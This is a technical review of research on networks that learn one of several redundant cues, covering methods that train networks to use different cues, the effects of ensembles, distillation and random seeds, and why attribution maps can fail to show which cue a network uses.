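In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) extended Shah and colleagues' pairs of digits and photographs to collages of four blocks, and used joint training on them. Each collage contains a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, a 0 or 1 from the SVHN collection of house numbers, a pullover or coat from Fashion-MNIST, and an automobile or truck from CIFAR-10. The four cues are redundant in the 51,200 training collages because all four blocks indicate the same label.

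The researchers converted the pictures to greyscale and shrank each block to 8 × 8 pixels. They made four test sets of 10,240 collages. Each set randomises three blocks and leaves one that matches the label.

They trained 32 small fully connected networks from different seeds and repeated the experiment five times. Every network relied on the handwritten digit, and none did better than chance on the other test sets. Changing the seed therefore didn't lead the networks to use another cue, although it did change which cue networks used in Shah and colleagues' data, where the cues were equally simple.

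Teney and colleagues also trained this architecture on collages in which only one block matched the label, to test how well it could use each block. It reached 99.7% accuracy for the handwritten digits but only 68.7% for the photographs. At this resolution a small network can't recognise all four blocks equally well, so the collages, like the original pairs, don't separate simplicity from other kinds of difficulty.

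### Penalising similar gradients

To get networks that use the other blocks, Teney and colleagues trained many networks together with this loss:

loss = Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(xₖ) · ∇gⱼ(xₖ)

Lᵢ is the ordinary classification loss of network i, so the first sum trains every network to label the training images correctly. In the second sum, gᵢ(xₖ) is the score that network i gives its top label for training image k, and ∇gᵢ(xₖ) is the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels. The dot multiplies two gradients pixel by pixel and adds up the results. The second sum covers every pair of networks and every training image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

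Suppose an image has three pixels, two in the digit and one in the photograph. If two networks both have the gradient (2, 0, 0), they use the same digit pixel and their penalty is 4. If the second network has the gradient (0, 0, 2) instead, it uses the photograph and the penalty is 0. But the penalty is also 0 if the second network has the gradient (0, 2, 0), even though both networks then use the same cue, the digit, through different pixels.

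The dot product can be negative when a change that raises one network's score lowers the other's. Minimising it can therefore reward networks for responding in opposite ways to the same change, as well as for responding to different changes. This seems not to have mattered much in practice, since taking the absolute values of the gradients before computing the dot product worked about as well.

The penalty uses only training images, but it can also affect predictions on new ones. For a new image x′ near a training image x, a network's score is roughly g(x) + (x′ − x) · ∇g(x). All the networks have to fit the training labels, so g(x) is similar for all of them. If their gradients differ, their scores for x′ differ more as x′ gets farther from x.

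The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the best network on each test set, averaged over five runs for the groups of networks.

| | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with only that block predictive | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| 32 ordinary networks | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 8 networks with the penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
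| 32 networks with the penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 networks with the penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |

With 96 networks, the method closed 87% of the gap between chance and the upper bound for house numbers, 79% for clothing and 63% for photographs. Picking the best of many networks can't explain these gains, because the ordinary networks were selected the same way and stayed near 50%. Penalizing the size of each network's gradients didn't help either, so the improvement seems to come from making the networks differ.

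Most of the selected networks specialised in one block. With 32 networks, the best one for house numbers scored 79.3% on the house-number test set and about 50% on the others. The best network for photographs was less specialised, also scoring 56.1% on clothing.

Training the networks one after another worked much less well. Each new network used different pixels of the handwritten digit and never moved to another block, which the three-pixel example shows can happen. Joint training works better, perhaps because many networks have to differ from one another at once and a small digit has a limited number of separate groups of useful pixels.

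The gains were smaller on ordinary photographs. One dataset shows each of six activities in a typical place during training (climbing on rock, for example) and in a different place during testing (climbing on ice). The best of 64 networks scored 67.1% with the diversity penalty and 64.9% without it. A simple penalty on gradient size reached 67.0%, so there is little evidence that diversity itself helped find a better network.

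### Disagreement on unlabelled images

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) compares networks' answers instead of their gradients. Its method, DivDis, needs a second set of images in which the cues sometimes conflict, but these images don't need labels.

DivDis trains one network with several *heads*, small final layers that share the earlier layers but give separate answers. Its loss has three parts. The first, a classification loss, trains every head to label the training images correctly. The second penalises the *mutual information* (how much one head's answers reveal about another's) between each pair of heads on the unlabelled images. The third discourages each head from giving nearly all the unlabelled images the same label.

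Suppose the digit and photograph are unrelated in the unlabelled images and both labels are equally common. The mutual information between two heads is one bit if both use the digit, because each head's answer determines the other's, and zero if one uses the digit and the other uses the photograph. Two heads that use the same cue but always give opposite answers also share one bit, so the penalty discourages this too. Rewarding disagreement would not discourage it.

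Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the original pairs of digits and photographs. It learned a head that scored over 75% on images with unrelated cues, compared with about 50% for ordinary training. They also tested it on Waterbirds after removing every training image whose background didn't match the bird. On the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy, an ordinary network scored 7.0% and DivDis scored 82.4%.

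The gradient penalty scored 33.4% on that test in Lee and colleagues' implementation, no better than an ordinary ensemble. But this comparison used only two networks, and the collage results suggest that the gradient method needs more than two.

Lee and colleagues made a fairer comparison on the collages, running both methods at the original resolution and at twice the width and height. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best network or head on each test set.

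| | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, 16 networks, original size | 99.7 | 86.3 | 65.9 | 60.8 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 networks, double size | 99.8 | 49.6 | 52.0 | 49.7 |
| DivDis, 4 heads, original size | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| DivDis, 4 heads, double size | 96.5 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 52.7 |

At double size, the gradient penalty found no cue except the handwritten digit. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of inputs. A larger digit has more pixels, so the networks can probably satisfy the penalty by using different parts of the digit instead of another block. DivDis was less affected, but it barely used the photographs at either size. It also had the advantage of training on unlabelled collages in which the blocks were unrelated.

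### The mix of unlabelled images

The best way to make networks disagree depends on how often the cues conflict in the unlabelled images. D-BAT, a method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains a new network to disagree with the previous one on as many of these images as possible. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), Benoit, Jiang and colleagues compared it with DivDis on digits paired with photographs. D-BAT worked best when the two cues always conflicted, and DivDis worked best when they were unrelated and so conflicted half the time. At other rates of conflict, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.

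Suppose the first network uses the digit and the two cues conflict in half of the unlabelled images. A second network that uses the photograph disagrees with the first on only that half. D-BAT rewards further disagreement, which pushes the second network away from the photograph and towards predicting the opposite of the digit's label. If the cues never conflict in the unlabelled images, neither method can separate them.

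Benoit and colleagues also found that the best architecture for D-BAT depended on the unlabelled images, even when the labelled training images were the same. With one unlabelled set, a fully connected network scored 89.2% and ResNet-18 scored 56.7%. With another, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and ResNet-18 scored 77.0%.

A newer method, ACE, tries to avoid assuming a particular mix. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the cues conflict in at least a certain share of the unlabelled images. In each batch, ACE trains the heads to disagree more confidently on the images where they already disagree most. It doesn't train them to disagree on the remaining images, where the cues may well agree.

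Daniels and colleagues tested two versions of ACE on six datasets with redundant cues. The version that assumed at least 10% conflict images did better than the other methods when the true share was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the share rose. The version that assumed at least 50% did best when the true share was 50% or more and poorly when it was lower. ACE therefore depends on a reasonable guess of the share of conflict images among the unlabelled images, though they also propose a way to estimate it without labels.

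*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes how to train networks to disagree without using a separate set of unlabelled data. *DIVERSE* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to explore the set of models that fit the data about equally well.

### How many networks

The right number of networks seems to depend on the number of cues. On the four-part collages, DivDis did better with four heads than with two. With two heads, its best scores were 98.1% for handwritten digits, 66.5% for house numbers and 62.5% for clothing, which suggests that one head was using a mixture of cues. Teney and colleagues warn that with too many networks, the intended rule may be split among several of them, none of which is good enough alone.

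Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from training more than two networks. On Waterbirds without exceptions, which has two main cues, one D-BAT model scored 57.1% on its worst combination whether they trained two, three, four or five networks. In a separate test with up to 64 heads, DivDis became less accurate as the number of heads increased. These results are compatible with the collage results if extra networks help only when there are additional useful cues to find.

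Benoit and colleagues also prove that a large, diverse group of networks may not contain a good one. Suppose the correct label for each of two new images is 0. Three networks could label them 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and 1 and 1. Each pair of networks agrees on at most one image, and no network gets more than one right. For some larger values of n, there can be 2n − 1 networks that each label at most half of n images correctly, with any two agreeing on at most half. Diversity is useful only if the architecture and training also favour rules that people might plausibly intend.

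### Choosing one of the networks

Even when the group contains the intended network, finding it requires extra information, because an ordinary held-out set can't identify it. The collage scores are for the networks that did best on labelled test collages. Teney and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs extra information only after training. However, in the experiment with activities, they also used the test images to set the strength of the penalty, because they found no reliable way to set it without them, so the extra information affected training too.

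DivDis needs very few labels to choose which head to keep. A person labels the images on which the heads disagree most, and the head with the most correct answers is kept. One label was enough for the digits and photographs, because when two heads disagree and there are only two possible labels, exactly one head is right.

Asking for labels where a single network is uncertain works less well. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates this with a simple classifier that has learned a shortcut. The classifier is highly confident on many images where the shortcut is wrong, so the procedure never requests their labels. A second head that uses the intended cue would disagree on those images and flag them for a person.

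A person can also choose a network without new labels, by looking at gradients or attribution maps. This works for the collages because each cue has its own block. It would be much harder to choose between a network that uses an object's colour and one that uses its shape, since both cues occupy the same part of the image.

More data of the same kind can't replace this outside information. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies methods that look for cues whose relation to the label stays the same across several datasets. It proves that identifying these stable cues can be impossible, even with unlimited data, if the shortcut doesn't vary distinguishably between the datasets.

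Lee and colleagues' test on chest X-rays shows how much someone may need to know in advance to use DivDis. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and many scans with this condition showed a chest drain used to treat it. On scans without a drain, a measure of how well the network ranked the cases rose from 0.717 to 0.737 with DivDis. But the researchers had chosen the unlabelled scans so that half showed a drain. To do this, they had to know beforehand that drains were a possible shortcut and which scans contained one.

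## Networks from different seeds that recognise cars by different parts

The methods in the previous section use a penalty to push networks towards different cues, but ordinary training may sometimes have the same effect. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, averaging the outputs of ten ResNet-34 networks trained from different seeds gives about five percentage points more accuracy than a single network. The ten networks have the same architecture and training data and are nearly equally accurate, so they must make different mistakes for averaging to help this much. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, propose that each network has learned a different selection of the redundant cues in the photographs.

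### Wheels or headlights

People can recognise a car by its wheels, its headlights or its windows. Most photographs of cars show all three, but some leave one out. For example, a photograph taken from the front may not show the wheels.

Allen-Zhu and Li reduce this to a thought experiment with two classes and two features for each. Suppose the classes are cars and cats, and the features are wheels and headlights for cars and eyes and ears for cats. In 80% of the car photographs both car features are visible, in 10% only the wheels are, and in 10% only the headlights are. The cat photographs follow the same pattern. Every photograph also contains one feature from the other class at a tenth of normal strength. For example, a car's headlight may look a little like a cat's eye.

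Wheels and headlights are redundant in most of these photographs, but each is missing from a tenth of the cars, so neither is sufficient alone. With the stars and moons, by contrast, a network could use only position and score 100% on held-out pictures. Here, a network that uses only wheels and eyes scores about 90% on a held-out set, because it has little other evidence when the feature it needs is missing. An ordinary test set therefore shows that the network has failed to learn some part, but not which one.

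### How the starting weights decide

Allen-Zhu and Li use a network in which a unit's output is proportional to z⁴ when its weighted sum z is small and positive. The gradient is then proportional to z³, so a unit that already responds slightly to wheels learns wheels much faster than one that responds even less.

Training can turn a small difference in a network's initial responses to two car parts into a very large one. Suppose the random starting weights make the strongest initial response to wheels 0.02 and the strongest to headlights 0.01, and each grows at a rate proportional to its cube. At first, the response to wheels grows eight times as fast. By the time the response to wheels is large, the response to headlights has only reached about 0.0115.

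In Allen-Zhu and Li's network, each unit processes one patch of the image at a time, so its response to wheels can grow without its response to headlights growing too. This allows a small lead for one feature to grow. In a fully connected network given two exact copies of a patch, the weights on both copies change by equal amounts, so a small lead for one copy doesn't grow.

Once the network responds strongly to wheels, it classifies 90% of the cars correctly and with high confidence. Those photographs, many of which also show headlights, now contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Only the photographs of cars without visible wheels still have a large loss. There are too few of them for the network to learn to recognise headlights, so it memorises each one by the random noise in it. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but the memorised noise doesn't help the network classify new photographs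 of cars without visible wheels.

Some starting weights can make a network learn headlights before wheels, even if wheels are consistently the stronger cue in the photographs. According to the theory, this can happen only if the difference in strength is limited. In the four-part collages, where the cues differed much more in difficulty, networks from every seed relied on the handwritten digit.

### Averaging networks and copying the average

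Suppose a photograph shows a car's headlights but not its wheels. Networks that have learned headlights give "car" a high score, and those that have learned wheels give it a score near zero. The average score across ten networks still favours "car". If each network independently has an equal chance of learning either part, the chance that all ten learned wheels is one in 1,024.

Averaging works here because a missing cue usually produces a weak score instead of a strong score for the wrong label. When the left and right patches conflicted, the networks predicted opposite labels and their votes tied. An ensemble can therefore do much better on photographs with missing parts and still fail on images whose patches conflict.

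A single network can also learn to imitate the ensemble, which is called *knowledge distillation*. It is trained to match the ensemble's full output for each photograph, such as 90% car and 10% cat, instead of just the label "car". Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the small second number carries the useful information. Suppose the headlights in a car photograph look slightly like a cat's eyes. The ensemble has learned to recognise cats by both eyes and ears, so it gives "cat" a small score. A network that has learned only ears gives "cat" no score, so it must also learn eyes to match the ensemble, which the plain label "car" would not require.

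In *self-distillation*, a student network learns to match a single teacher network with the same architecture. If each class has two features and each network independently learns one of them, the student can end up with both its own features and its teacher's. On average, that is three quarters of all the features instead of half.

### What the theorems assume

Allen-Zhu and Li prove versions of these claims for data with many classes. Let μ be the share of images in which one of the two features is almost absent. The theorems say that, with high probability:

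- a single network fits all the training images but has a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ
- an ensemble has a test error of at most 0.001μ
- a network trained to copy the ensemble also has a test error of at most 0.001μ
- a self-distilled network has a test error of at most 0.26μ.

*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) builds on the first of these theorems and restates it as nearly 50% accuracy on images that show only one feature.

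The network in the proofs has two layers, with the convolutional units described above, and learns by gradient descent on the whole training set at once. Each image is a collection of patches. A feature occupies a few of them, and the rest contain noise and faint traces of other features. The features are perpendicular to one another, so the network doesn't partly learn one by learning another. Images with a missing feature are rare, with only a few per class in the training set. The self-distillation theorem also assumes that the two features of a class are about equally strong.

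These assumptions are strong, especially the division of each class into two separate features. A wheel and a headlight often share edges, colours and surroundings, and a deep network may combine them. The proofs show that networks trained from different seeds can learn different redundant cues, but experiments are needed to establish whether ResNets do so on photographs.

### Which explanations the accuracies rule out

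Allen-Zhu and Li compared several ways of using ten networks. The table gives some of their test accuracies on CIFAR-100, in percent. The first number in a network's name is its depth, and the second, if there is one, is how much wider it is than the basic version.

| | Single network, mean of ten | Ensemble of ten | Networks trained jointly as one | Copy of the ensemble | Self-distilled network |
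|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7 | 76.9 | 68.9 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 73.2 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 81.8 (four networks) | 83.8 | 83.6 |

The ensemble's advantage probably doesn't come from averaging out bad training runs, because the single networks all fit the training data and the standard deviation of their test accuracy is less than half a point. The larger size of ten networks combined doesn't seem to explain it either, since training their sum as one large model made the two smaller architectures worse and barely changed the largest.

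The success of distillation counts against a third explanation, that each seed supplies a different fixed set of random features and the ensemble does better because it combines more of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with kernel models, in which the starting weights fix the features and training only combines them. With a kernel model based on a small ResNet, an ensemble raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.2% to 73.3%. Joint training did even better, at 74.7%, but a single model trained to copy the ensemble got only 68.8%. Ordinary networks show the opposite pattern, and can evidently learn from an ensemble what they don't learn from the labels alone.

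In practice, copying is less complete than in the theorem. The ResNet-34 copy recovers about 40% of the ensemble's advantage, and the ResNet-28-10 copy about 72%. Ensembles of ten copies improve on a single copy by 2.0 and 1.1 points respectively, so the copies must still differ from one another. Allen-Zhu and Li write that ensembles of copies don't outperform the original ensembles, but on CIFAR-100 they do for three of the six architectures, by less than 0.2 points. Averaging copies still adds less than averaging the original networks, which fits the idea that the copies have more features in common.

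To check whether different seeds alone make ensembles more accurate, the researchers made artificial data from random Gaussian numbers and labelled them with another small network. These data have no separate parts like wheels and headlights, and ensembles gave essentially no improvement. This comparison is a little unfair to the ensembles because it uses the best of ten single networks, while the CIFAR comparison uses the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1 point among single networks, the best of ten would typically be 0.8 to 1.5 points above the mean. That difference could hide a small gain, but is very unlikely to hide one of five points.

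### Heatmaps and artificial views

These accuracies don't show which part of a car a network uses. To examine this, Allen-Zhu and Li made heatmaps, a form of attribution map, for ten ResNet-34 networks and their ensemble on several photographs of cars. The highlighted areas differ between networks, and Allen-Zhu and Li take this as evidence that the networks recognise the same car by different parts.

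The maps illustrate the theory well but are weak evidence for it. They come from a handful of photographs, and two networks that depend on the same parts can produce different maps. A stronger test would be to cover the wheels or the headlights in many photographs and record which networks then fail. If the theory is right, covering the wheels should sharply reduce the accuracy of some networks and barely affect others.

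Another of their experiments does control what each network can use, but it varies a network's internal channels instead of parts of a car. A channel is the set of responses that one filter gives across an image. The researchers froze the earlier layers of a trained ResNet and used the channels from those layers as input for new networks. Each new network received all the channels, only a fraction of them, or averages over groups of channels.

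The table gives CIFAR-100 accuracy, in percent, for one version with 64 channels. In the second row, each of the eight networks receives a different eighth of the channels. In the third row, they all receive the same eight averages.

| Input to each network | Single network | Ensemble of eight |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 channels | 76.1 | 79.6 |
| A separate group of eight channels | 69.2 | 78.2 |
| Eight averages, each over eight channels | 68.9 | 72.9 |

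An eighth of the channels is enough for 69.2% accuracy in a task with 100 classes, so the groups must contain much of the same information about the label. In a wider network with 320 channels, accuracy falls even less, from 80.8% to 79.0%.

The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, because in both the single networks are about equally accurate and the eight networks have different seeds. Averaging their outputs adds nine points when the networks receive different channels, but only four when they receive the same ones. Differences in input therefore account for much of the gain, and even a weak network can improve the ensemble.

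However, it was the researchers who divided the channels. The experiment shows that photographs contain overlapping information that an ensemble can combine, but it does not show that networks with access to all of that information would use different portions of it because of their seeds. A channel also does not correspond to a part of a car, so two groups of channels could both describe wheels.

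### Repeated self-distillation

If a student learns its teacher's features plus some of its own, as the theory holds, a second student trained on the first one's outputs should learn still more, and accuracy should keep rising. Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Revisiting Self-Distillation* by training three generations of students on CIFAR-10. The table gives mean accuracy over three runs, in percent, with the true labels and the teacher's outputs weighted equally. "Augmented" means training with heavily altered copies of the images, which improves accuracy.

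| | Teacher | First student | Second student | Third student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.57 | 95.84 | 95.60 | 95.59 |
| ResNet18, augmented | 97.15 | 97.40 | 97.36 | 97.38 |
| VGG16 | 94.39 | 94.50 | 94.26 | 94.16 |
| VGG16, augmented | 96.19 | 96.49 | 96.36 | 96.39 |

The first student beats its teacher in every row, but later students don't keep improving. Pham and colleagues conclude that the theory may not be enough to explain self-distillation.

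The lack of improvement from a second round of self-distillation is weaker evidence than it appears from the table. With two features per class, the teacher misses half of the features, the first student a quarter and the second an eighth, so each gain should be half the previous one. For ResNet18 without augmentation, the second gain would be about 0.13 points, and the standard deviations in that row are as high as 0.17. Allen-Zhu and Li had already reported that repeating self-distillation adds very little.

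The drop from the first student to the second is harder to explain, because accuracy shouldn't fall if the second student has learned everything the first one did. Without augmentation, the drop occurs for both architectures at all three weightings that Pham and colleagues tried, and accuracy usually returns to about the teacher's level. With augmentation, accuracy rises in three cases and falls in three.

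Pham and colleagues also found that an ensemble always beat a student trained to copy it, which they regard as a contradiction of the theory. This is a problem for the exact theorem, but a real student may copy imperfectly for many reasons, and Allen-Zhu and Li's own tables show the same gap. Pham and colleagues also found that averaging a teacher with its successive students worked less well than averaging independently trained networks. This fits the theory, because if students inherit their teachers' features, the group has fewer different features to combine.

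Pham and colleagues suggest instead that self-distillation finds *flatter* solutions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. On CIFAR-10, the first student was flatter than its teacher and later students weren't consistently flatter still, which matches the accuracies. But the house-number results in their appendix are a counterexample. The first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.9% against 95.2%) but slightly less flat on both of their measures. The second student was much flatter than the first but less accurate.

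The flatness and feature explanations could both be true, because learning to recognise an additional part of a car could also lead a network to a flatter minimum. Pham and colleagues measured the students' accuracy and flatness but not which parts they used. Their experiments cast doubt on the theory's account of self-distillation more than on its central claim that networks trained from different seeds can learn to recognise cars by different parts.

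### Matching units between networks

We can compare networks more directly by looking for the same features inside them. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks similar to AlexNet on ImageNet, each from a different seed. The networks' accuracies were between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers recorded how strongly every unit responded across the validation images, then looked for pairs of units in different networks whose responses rose and fell together.

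Many units in the first network had a near-perfect counterpart in the second. Others had no good match, so some features appear to arise in one network and not another. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of the first network's units had no match in the second network with a correlation above 0.5. The share was 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Using mutual information instead of correlation gave much the same matches in the layers tested.

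These percentages overstate how much the networks differ. Two networks can hold the same information but divide it among their units differently. One might describe faces with six units and the other with five, which would leave at least one unit without a one-to-one match. Li, Yosinski and colleagues therefore tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of several units in the other network. An average of 4.7 units was enough for good predictions in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. The early layers thus have more in common than the one-to-one matches suggest.

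In the third to fifth layers, predictions were poor even when every unit was available. The researchers didn't know whether the networks had learned different features in these layers, where one would expect to find detectors for wheels and headlights, or whether their method had failed to find the relationship. Even finding matching wheel detectors in both networks wouldn't show that both rely on wheels, since a network can represent a cue without using it.

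Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, made a much larger comparison, of 162 vision models. They used 50 dimensions per model to summarise how it grouped 22,248 photographs of objects, then measured how often each dimension recurred in the other models. Most models had both widely shared and highly specific dimensions. People could make sense of nearly all the shared ones, which often corresponded to kinds of object such as animals or food, but found no clear pattern in 78% of the most specific ones.

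The model-specific dimensions were at least as important as the shared ones for describing how a model groups images. But these models differ in architecture, training data and training method as well as seed, so the study can't show how much of the variation is due to chance. It suggests that the differences between models may not be as easy to name as "this one uses wheels".

### Equal scores and different answers

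D'Amour and colleagues approached the question with stress tests, which measure how networks behave on unusual images. Besides the 50 ResNet-50 networks, they tested 30 copies of a much larger network, Big Transfer (BiT). All 30 started from the same weights, pretrained on about 300 million images. They differed only in the seed for further training on ImageNet and in how the researchers initialised the new weights.

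On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies' mean accuracy was 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. On very low-contrast versions, the mean was 46.2% and the standard deviation was 1.9 points, about twenty times as large. Pixelation, which had separated the ResNet-50 copies most clearly, produced a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The alteration that best reveals hidden differences therefore varies with the kind of network, and passing one such test doesn't guarantee that retraining is harmless.

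D'Amour and colleagues also used ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, and compared it with ImageNet photographs from the same 113 classes. On average, two copies of BiT gave different labels to 9.4% of the ImageNet photographs and 25.3% of the ObjectNet ones. For ResNet-50, the figures were 24.5% and 50.9%.

Some of this increase in disagreement follows from lower accuracy. The ResNet-50 copies labelled only about 26% of the ObjectNet images correctly, and two networks that are both wrong can easily choose different wrong labels. The researchers therefore checked whether some copies were consistently better than others. The copies' accuracies varied more than expected by chance on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50), but only about as much as expected by chance on ordinary ImageNet images.

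The same problem appeared in a network for detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies that differed only in the random initialisation of the last training stage, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera that wasn't in the training data. The copies' performance varied more on these pictures than on the standard test set. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the new type.

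Like the earlier ResNet-50 results, these results don't show that the networks use different cues. To link the variation to particular cues, the tests would have to alter those cues one at a time.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In Allen-Zhu and Li's proofs, the starting weights are the only source of randomness, because every training step uses all the images. In practice, randomness also comes from the order of the data and from dropout, which switches off random units during training. Apicella and colleagues varied these three sources separately in pools of 100 networks. Changing the starting weights often made networks disagree more about individual images than changing the data order or dropout did, even though fewer of those networks came close to the best accuracy.

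This supports the theory's emphasis on the starting weights. The evidence from the attribution maps is less clear. On the tabular data, attributions generally differed most between networks with different starting weights, but on the image data, the three sources of randomness had more similar effects.

Many current vision networks start from weights already trained on a large collection of images rather than from random weights, so the seed may have less effect on what they learn. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compares networks fine-tuned to identify North American birds. Two networks fine-tuned with different seeds from the same pretrained network, DINO, had an average similarity of about 0.89 in the visual concepts they learned. Networks that started from two different pretraining methods had a similarity of about 0.80. The seed changed the concepts,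 but less than the pretraining did. This estimate is rough because it uses only two seeds, and it doesn't cover the effect of the seed used in pretraining.

Some of the apparent variation between seeds may come from the tools used to inspect the networks. *The Explainability Illusion* (October 2026) examines what can be decoded from individual patches of a vision transformer, and distinguishes networks whose explanations are aligned, inverted or uninformative. In one controlled setup, networks trained with three different seeds on the same data distribution covered all three types. Changing the seed also changed the patterns in ordinary transformer classifiers, sometimes differently for different groups of classes. If maps highlight the wheels in one network and the background in another, they may therefore reflect how readable each network is, as well as any difference in the parts the networks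 use.

Other summaries of attribution maps vary less between seeds. To detect shortcuts, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into regions and correlates the importance that different networks give them. When the researchers retrained ResNet50 and InceptionV3 from several seeds, two of their three correlation measures were highly stable and the third only slightly less so. Maps for individual images can change from run to run, as they do for networks trained on brain scans, while the overall ranking of regions stays much the same. But a stable ranking doesn't rule out the variation that Allen-Zhu and Li describe. Wheels and headlights appear in different places in different photographs, so one network could rely on wheels and another on headlights with little difference in the average importance of any fixed region.

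## Two objects that each give the answer, and what attribution maps show

An attribution map is useful evidence only if it highlights what the network uses, and for an ordinary trained network nobody knows what that is. Researchers often try to solve this problem by creating images in which the only informative objects are ones they put there. They reason that an accurate network must use those objects, so a good map should highlight them.

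Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give a small counterexample in *AttributionLab*. They trained a network on two images, one per class. The first shows a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge. The second shows a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The central and edge objects are redundant cues, and the network learned to label both images correctly. The researchers then made two versions of each image, one with only the edge object and one with only the central object. The network scored 100% on the edge objects and 50%, which is chance, on the central ones.

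A test that treats every designed cue as ground truth would give full marks to a map that highlighted both objects, even though the network seems to use only one of them. It would take marks off a map that correctly left the centre dark.

With two test images, an accuracy of 50% means that the network gave both central objects the same label. The central object could still have changed the network's output score without changing the label. The edge objects differ in position as well as shape, whereas the central ones differ only in shape. A network that just detected whether something was near the lower right edge would therefore get the reported results.

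The experiment shows that a network can ignore a designed cue, which is enough for the argument. One network and two training images can't show how often this happens. The four-part collages of Teney and colleagues are better evidence of that, since every ordinary network trained on them relied on the handwritten digit.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that designing the images isn't enough. In their main tests they also set the network's weights by hand, so they knew which pixels it used. We can do the same on paper with much smaller networks and calculate every score exactly.

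### Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values

Gradient methods score each pixel by its input gradient, as Ross and colleagues did to identify the corner rule. Occlusion methods cover one part of the image, often with black or grey, and measure how much the output falls.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For an image, all the cues are removed and then put back one at a time, and the change in output is recorded for each. This change depends on which cues are already there, so a cue's Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. Two cues have two orders, but 16 have about 21 trillion, so methods for images have to approximate the average.

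*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) describes 26 methods in terms of three choices: how to remove part of the input, which output to measure, and how to summarise the results for each part.

### Four networks that agree on the training data

Suppose an image can contain two cues, each present (1) or absent (0). In training, the cues are always both present or both absent, and the network should output 1 when they are present and 0 otherwise. The table compares four networks that do this perfectly. One uses only the first cue, one outputs 1 if either cue is present, one outputs 1 only if both are present, and one outputs the average of the two.

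| | First cue only | Either cue suffices | Both required | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both cues | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with the first cue alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Output with the second cue alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Output with neither cue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall when the first cue is removed | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Fall when the second cue is removed | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Shapley value of the first cue | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
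| Shapley value of the second cue | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Removing one cue doesn't change the either-cue network's output, so occlusion gives both cues a score of zero. Yet the network depends completely on the two cues together, because removing both drops its output from 1 to 0. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports similar behaviour on some photographs, where a small patch was enough for a network to classify the object but removing that patch didn't lower its confidence.

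Gradients can fail in the same way. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, a small change to either one doesn't affect the output, so both gradients are zero.

Shapley values avoid the zeros, but they assign one half to each cue in the either-cue, both-required and averaging networks, so they can't distinguish the three. In the either-cue network, the first cue restored raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. In the both-required network, the first adds nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each cue comes first in one of the two orders, so its average contribution is one half in both networks. In the averaging network, each cue adds one half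 in either order.

Attribution methods commonly give equal scores to cues with identical effects and make the scores add up to the total change in the output. Any method that does both must give each cue one half in three of the networks, because the total change is 1 and the two cues have identical effects in those networks.

*Integrated gradients*, one such method, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, such as a black one, to the actual image. If the output of the both-required network stays at zero until the two inputs add up to 1 and then rises, all of its gradient comes from the second half of the path. In the either-cue network of Shrikumar and colleagues, all of the gradient comes from the first half, but the total is the same.

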